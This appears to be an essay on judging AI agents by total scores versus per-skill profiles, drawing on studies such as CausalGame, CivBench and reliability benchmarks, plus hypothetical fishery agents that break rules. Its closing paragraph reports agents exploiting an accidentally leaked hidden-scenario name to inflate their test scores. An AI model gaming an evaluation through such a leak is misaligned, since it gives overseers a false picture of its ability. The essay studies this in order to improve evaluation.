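When agents have different strengths, the right choice can depend on how the owner will use the agent. On requests to call software tools, Faghih and colleagues found nearly equal averages for GPT-5.4 Mini and Qwen3 1.7B. GPT-5.4 Mini led by 9.6 points when all five attempts had to succeed and trailed by 6.8 when one success was enough. Developers should prefer GPT-5.4 Mini for an agent that runs unattended, but might prefer Qwen if their software checks each call and retries the failures, although Qwen would need about 28% more calls for each request it can handle.

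Agent R in the fishery is a similar case. Its main weakness is breaking the rules, which an owner can correct easily by approving every planned catch before the boats leave, but not if the agent runs alone for a season.

### CausalGame: the same survival rate for different reasons

The remaining premise is that separate scores reveal these differences in how agents fail. *CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that design drones. An agent divides protection among seven parts, such as the engine, wings and antenna. It can send out up to 200 drones in at most ten batches, but it sees damage only on those that return. It then submits a final design, and the simulation flies 1,000 drones of that design.

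Half of the difficulty is that the survivors are misleading. In one family of scenarios, a working antenna gives away the drone's position, so the drones that return tend to have broken antennas. An agent that responds by strengthening the antenna gets more drones shot down. (The enemy follows fixed equations, so this isn't strictly a strategic setting.)

The best of 30 models, Claude Opus 4.5, got 68.0% of its drones home on average, while the best possible designs would save 78–85%. Chen and colleagues point out that the survival rate alone "cannot distinguish why agents fail", so they had three language models score each agent's account of its design with a 16-point rubric. The rubric gave eleven points for causal reasoning, two for experimental evidence, two for reflecting on mistakes and one for linking data to conclusions. On each of the three causal criteria, 87–92% of sessions scored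 zero. In the harder family of scenarios, only two sessions produced a near-optimal design. Both scored zero for causal reasoning, so those agents apparently found their designs by trial and error.

Among agents whose designs saved 75–85% of drones during the experiments, those that met all three causal criteria did on average 3.0 points better in the final test than in the experiments, while the others did 4.5 points worse. This is the strongest evidence that the rubric adds information beyond the experimental survival rates. No other part of the rubric made a meaningful difference.

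This comparison probably rests on few agents, because few met all the causal criteria. The judges' scores were also less reliable on those criteria (0.61–0.64, where 1 is perfect) than on the rest of the rubric (0.85–0.89).

Chen and colleagues then sorted the sessions into four patterns of failure. They labeled 68.4% "No Engagement", meaning the agent neither ran meaningful experiments nor identified a cause. But the software wouldn't accept a final design until the agent had sent out at least one batch, so every agent that submitted a design had done some experimenting. An agent gets credit for experimental evidence by citing specific results, so one that experimented carefully but left those results out of its report could get the same label as one that guessed. Separate scores help diagnose failures only to the extent that the evidence behind each score reflects the ability it is supposed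 to measure.

### The case for totals

The best evidence for relying on a total comes from the betting games of Shadarevian and colleagues. Over 40,412 matches, they estimated how many chips each of 12 models would win per game against average opposition. They then checked whether this one number predicted results in games not used to estimate it.

| New games | Rank correlation with the original leaderboard |
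|---|---|
| Ten fresh betting games | 0.96 |
| Ten generated games without betting | 0.83 |
| Three card games, a board game, a market and a negotiation | 0.66 to 0.88 for each game, 0.95 for all six together |

The leaderboard's total score seems to contain information about strategic play that a general ranking lacks. When Shadarevian and colleagues controlled for the models' scores on LMArena, a general leaderboard, the total's correlation with results on the last six games was still 0.90. The exact figure is very uncertain because there were only ten models, and the confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 1.00. Someone who must choose a model for a new two-player game and can't test it first would do well to look at the total score.

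The same study also looked for differences between the models' profiles by estimating how each model's advantage changed along five features of the games, such as the amount of private information. Only 11 of the 60 estimates were statistically clear, and six of those concerned how much a good decision depends on later play.

The leaderboard doesn't account for every difference between the models, however. Differences specific to one model in one game were about a third as large as the overall differences between models. Without Llama 3.3 70B, which was far behind the rest, they were about two thirds as large, though this figure is very imprecise. Ranking the models by matches won instead of chips also changes the order, and the two rankings correlate at only 0.77.

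Wins give even less information in the computer game Civilization V, which lasts hundreds of turns and had eight players and one winner per game in *CivBench* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). The study instead used programs trained on finished games to estimate every player's chance of victory on every turn. Language models chose the strategy, such as which kind of victory to pursue, and the game's built-in AI carried it out.

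The researchers checked this estimate in three ways. It predicted winners better than the game's own score, which worked well only for victories by conquest. It relied on plausible signs of strength, such as growth and influence, although military strength counted for surprisingly little even in conquests. Seven estimators also gave the players similar ratings, with an average correlation of 0.925. Other tests with a total score rarely get this much scrutiny.

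On the resulting scale, the built-in AI's strategy scored 1500. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 1497, and MiniMax M2.5, with a second model summarizing the game for it, scored 1491. Sonnet and MiniMax had very different styles. Sonnet spent 65% of its time pursuing a scientific victory, while MiniMax divided most of its time between culture and conquest.

These habits seem specific to each model. Chen and colleagues recorded how each model switched between goals, with and without the summaries. The patterns from the two conditions correlated at 0.76 when they came from the same model and 0.07 when they came from different models. This result, from a strategic setting, supports the premise that agents with similar totals can differ. But a habit isn't necessarily a fault. Most models switched goals mainly when they were losing, and the researchers leave open whether that reflects too little initiative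 or admirable persistence.

### Choosing an agent and repairing one

An owner can use a total score to choose the best agent for a job if the test resembles the job, the weights match the owner's priorities and the gap between agents' scores is larger than the noise. But the total alone doesn't show what a developer needs to change to repair an agent, because very different faults can lower it by the same amount.

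In CivBench, adding the summaries raised Kimi K2.5's rating by 67 points and lowered Sonnet's by 99. These ratings are enough for a developer to decide not to use the summaries with Sonnet, but they don't show whether the summaries omitted something Sonnet needed or Sonnet relied on them too much.

Shadarevian and colleagues came closer to diagnosing how models fail by varying what the models knew. They had models play against simple programs, sometimes with the program's full strategy in the prompt. On five games that the researchers could solve exactly, they scored each model from 0 for the worst possible response to 1 for the best.

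| Model | Opponent's strategy hidden | Opponent's strategy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.81 | 1.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 |

A score can slightly exceed 1 through luck. GPT-5.4 played almost perfectly once it knew what the opponent would do, so a developer could improve it by helping it infer strategies from play. Llama did no better when told the opponent's strategy, which suggests that it couldn't work out the best response. But its score with the strategy hidden could plausibly be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.79, so disclosure may have helped somewhat. The leaderboard shows a gap of 3.2 chips per game between the two models, but no breakdown of that gap would have distinguished trouble inferring a strategy from trouble responding to it as well as this experiment did.

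### What a profile hides in turn

Separate scores are still averages and can hide faults the same way totals do. Suppose a program checks two agents, T and U, against the fishery's rules 1,000 times each.

| Rule | Checks | T's breaches | U's breaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay within the catch limit | 600 | 30, each by less than 0.2 tonnes | 0 |
| Report the catch on time | 350 | 20, each by a few hours | 0 |
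| Stay out of the spawning ground while it is closed | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Compliance | 1,000 | 95% | 95% |

A capability profile would give agents T and U the same compliance score, 0.95. T makes small, scattered mistakes, but U enters the spawning ground every time it is closed, which could destroy the fishery.

Some faults are so rare that they barely change an average. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) and left safety out of their overall score for this reason. Their example is an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%. They report separately how often an agent breaks a rule and how much harm it does when it breaks one, weighting low, medium and high severity at 0.25, 0.5 and 1.

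The violation rate and the average severity should be reported separately because a combined score can hide how severe an agent's breaches are. Rabanser and colleagues also combine them into a safety score, which is 1 minus the product of the two. Suppose T and U both have a violation rate of 0.05, but T's breaches are all low in severity (weight 0.25) and U's are all high (weight 1). T scores 1 − 0.05 × 0.25 ≈ 0.99 and U scores 1 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.95, so both look safe. On severity alone, measured as 1 minus the average weight, T scores 0.75 and U scores 0.

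Other faults appear only in one situation. In Payne's simulated nuclear crises, for example, GPT-5.2 won three of its six games against Claude Sonnet 4, but it won all three games with a deadline and lost all three without one. The games with deadlines also used different crises, so something else about those crises may explain the difference.

Forecasts failed in a similar way. Near the end of games with deadlines, Payne's models often identified danger signs but still predicted restraint. In one game, Gemini 3 Flash wrote that GPT-5.2's false alarms might be cover for a real strike, but it then forecast only a nuclear threat and lost to an all-out attack. Averaging forecast error over the whole game gives that turn the same weight as an uneventful one.

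The average can also hide faults that occur together. Suppose two more agents, V and W, each misstate the fish stock in 10 of 100 seasons and underestimate the other fleet in 10, so their profiles are identical. V makes these mistakes in 20 different seasons, while W makes both in the same 10. If either mistake alone does little damage but the two together lead to disastrous overfishing, W causes ten disasters and V causes none.

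### Comparing the remedies

Evaluators can add several kinds of evidence to a profile, and each catches different faults.

| Remedy | Rare disaster | Fault in one situation, like U's | Faults that coincide, like W's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the worst result | Yes, if it happens during the test | Shows one breach, but not that it is habitual | Shows one bad season, but not its causes |
| Break results down by rule and situation | Only if the disasters share a situation | Yes | No, unless they share a situation |
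| Count errors that occur together | No | No | Yes |
| Read the records | Only if someone opens the right one | Probably | Probably |

An agent's worst result is simple to report, but it depends on the length of the test, as does the share of games with a violation. Comparing two agents' worst results is therefore fair only if both play the same number of games. In Payne's 21 games, only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, and it did so once in roughly 650 choices by all the models, so a test half as long could easily have missed it.

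Breaking down the total score by type of failure is probably the most useful addition for the least effort. Rabanser and colleagues divided rule violations by customer-service agents into four types and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common type for every model, so a developer could start with those. They also ran each task five times, which helps to distinguish a fixed fault from bad luck. U, for example, has a fixed fault and would enter the spawning ground in all five runs.

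Breaking a total score into small groups of games can produce false alarms. If an evaluator compares two equally good agents in 20 separate situations and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm in each, the chance of at least one is 64%. Shadarevian and colleagues corrected for this when they counted the 11 clear results among their 60. An evaluator can also limit the problem by choosing the important situations in advance, such as closures and deadlines, and running extra games in them.

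Counting joint errors takes even more data, because four pass-or-fail measures give 16 combinations, many of which will be rare. It helps to compare the count with the number expected by chance. If W's two kinds of mistake were unrelated, they would coincide in about one season in 100, so ten such seasons in 100 are a strong sign of a common cause.

Reading the records is slow, but it can uncover faults that nobody thought to score. In CausalGame, Chen and colleagues examined the sequence of designs in 504 sessions from the antenna scenarios. In 9.7% of them, the agent tried a suitably weak antenna and then submitted a strong one. In one session, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 70% survival with an antenna strength of 5, then submitted a design with a strength of 10. Its final result alone would suggest that it had never found the better setting.

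They also noticed that some early reports contained details the agents seemingly should not have known. The software had accidentally exposed the name of the hidden scenario, and agents were using it. On the trials where this happened, access to the name raised survival by 18.5 points on average, and GLM-5.1's rose from 66% to 94%. This counted as success in the survival rate, and it might also have done so under a rubric that rewards a correct explanation. The researchers found the leak by reading the agents' reports and asking how the agents could have known what they wrote.
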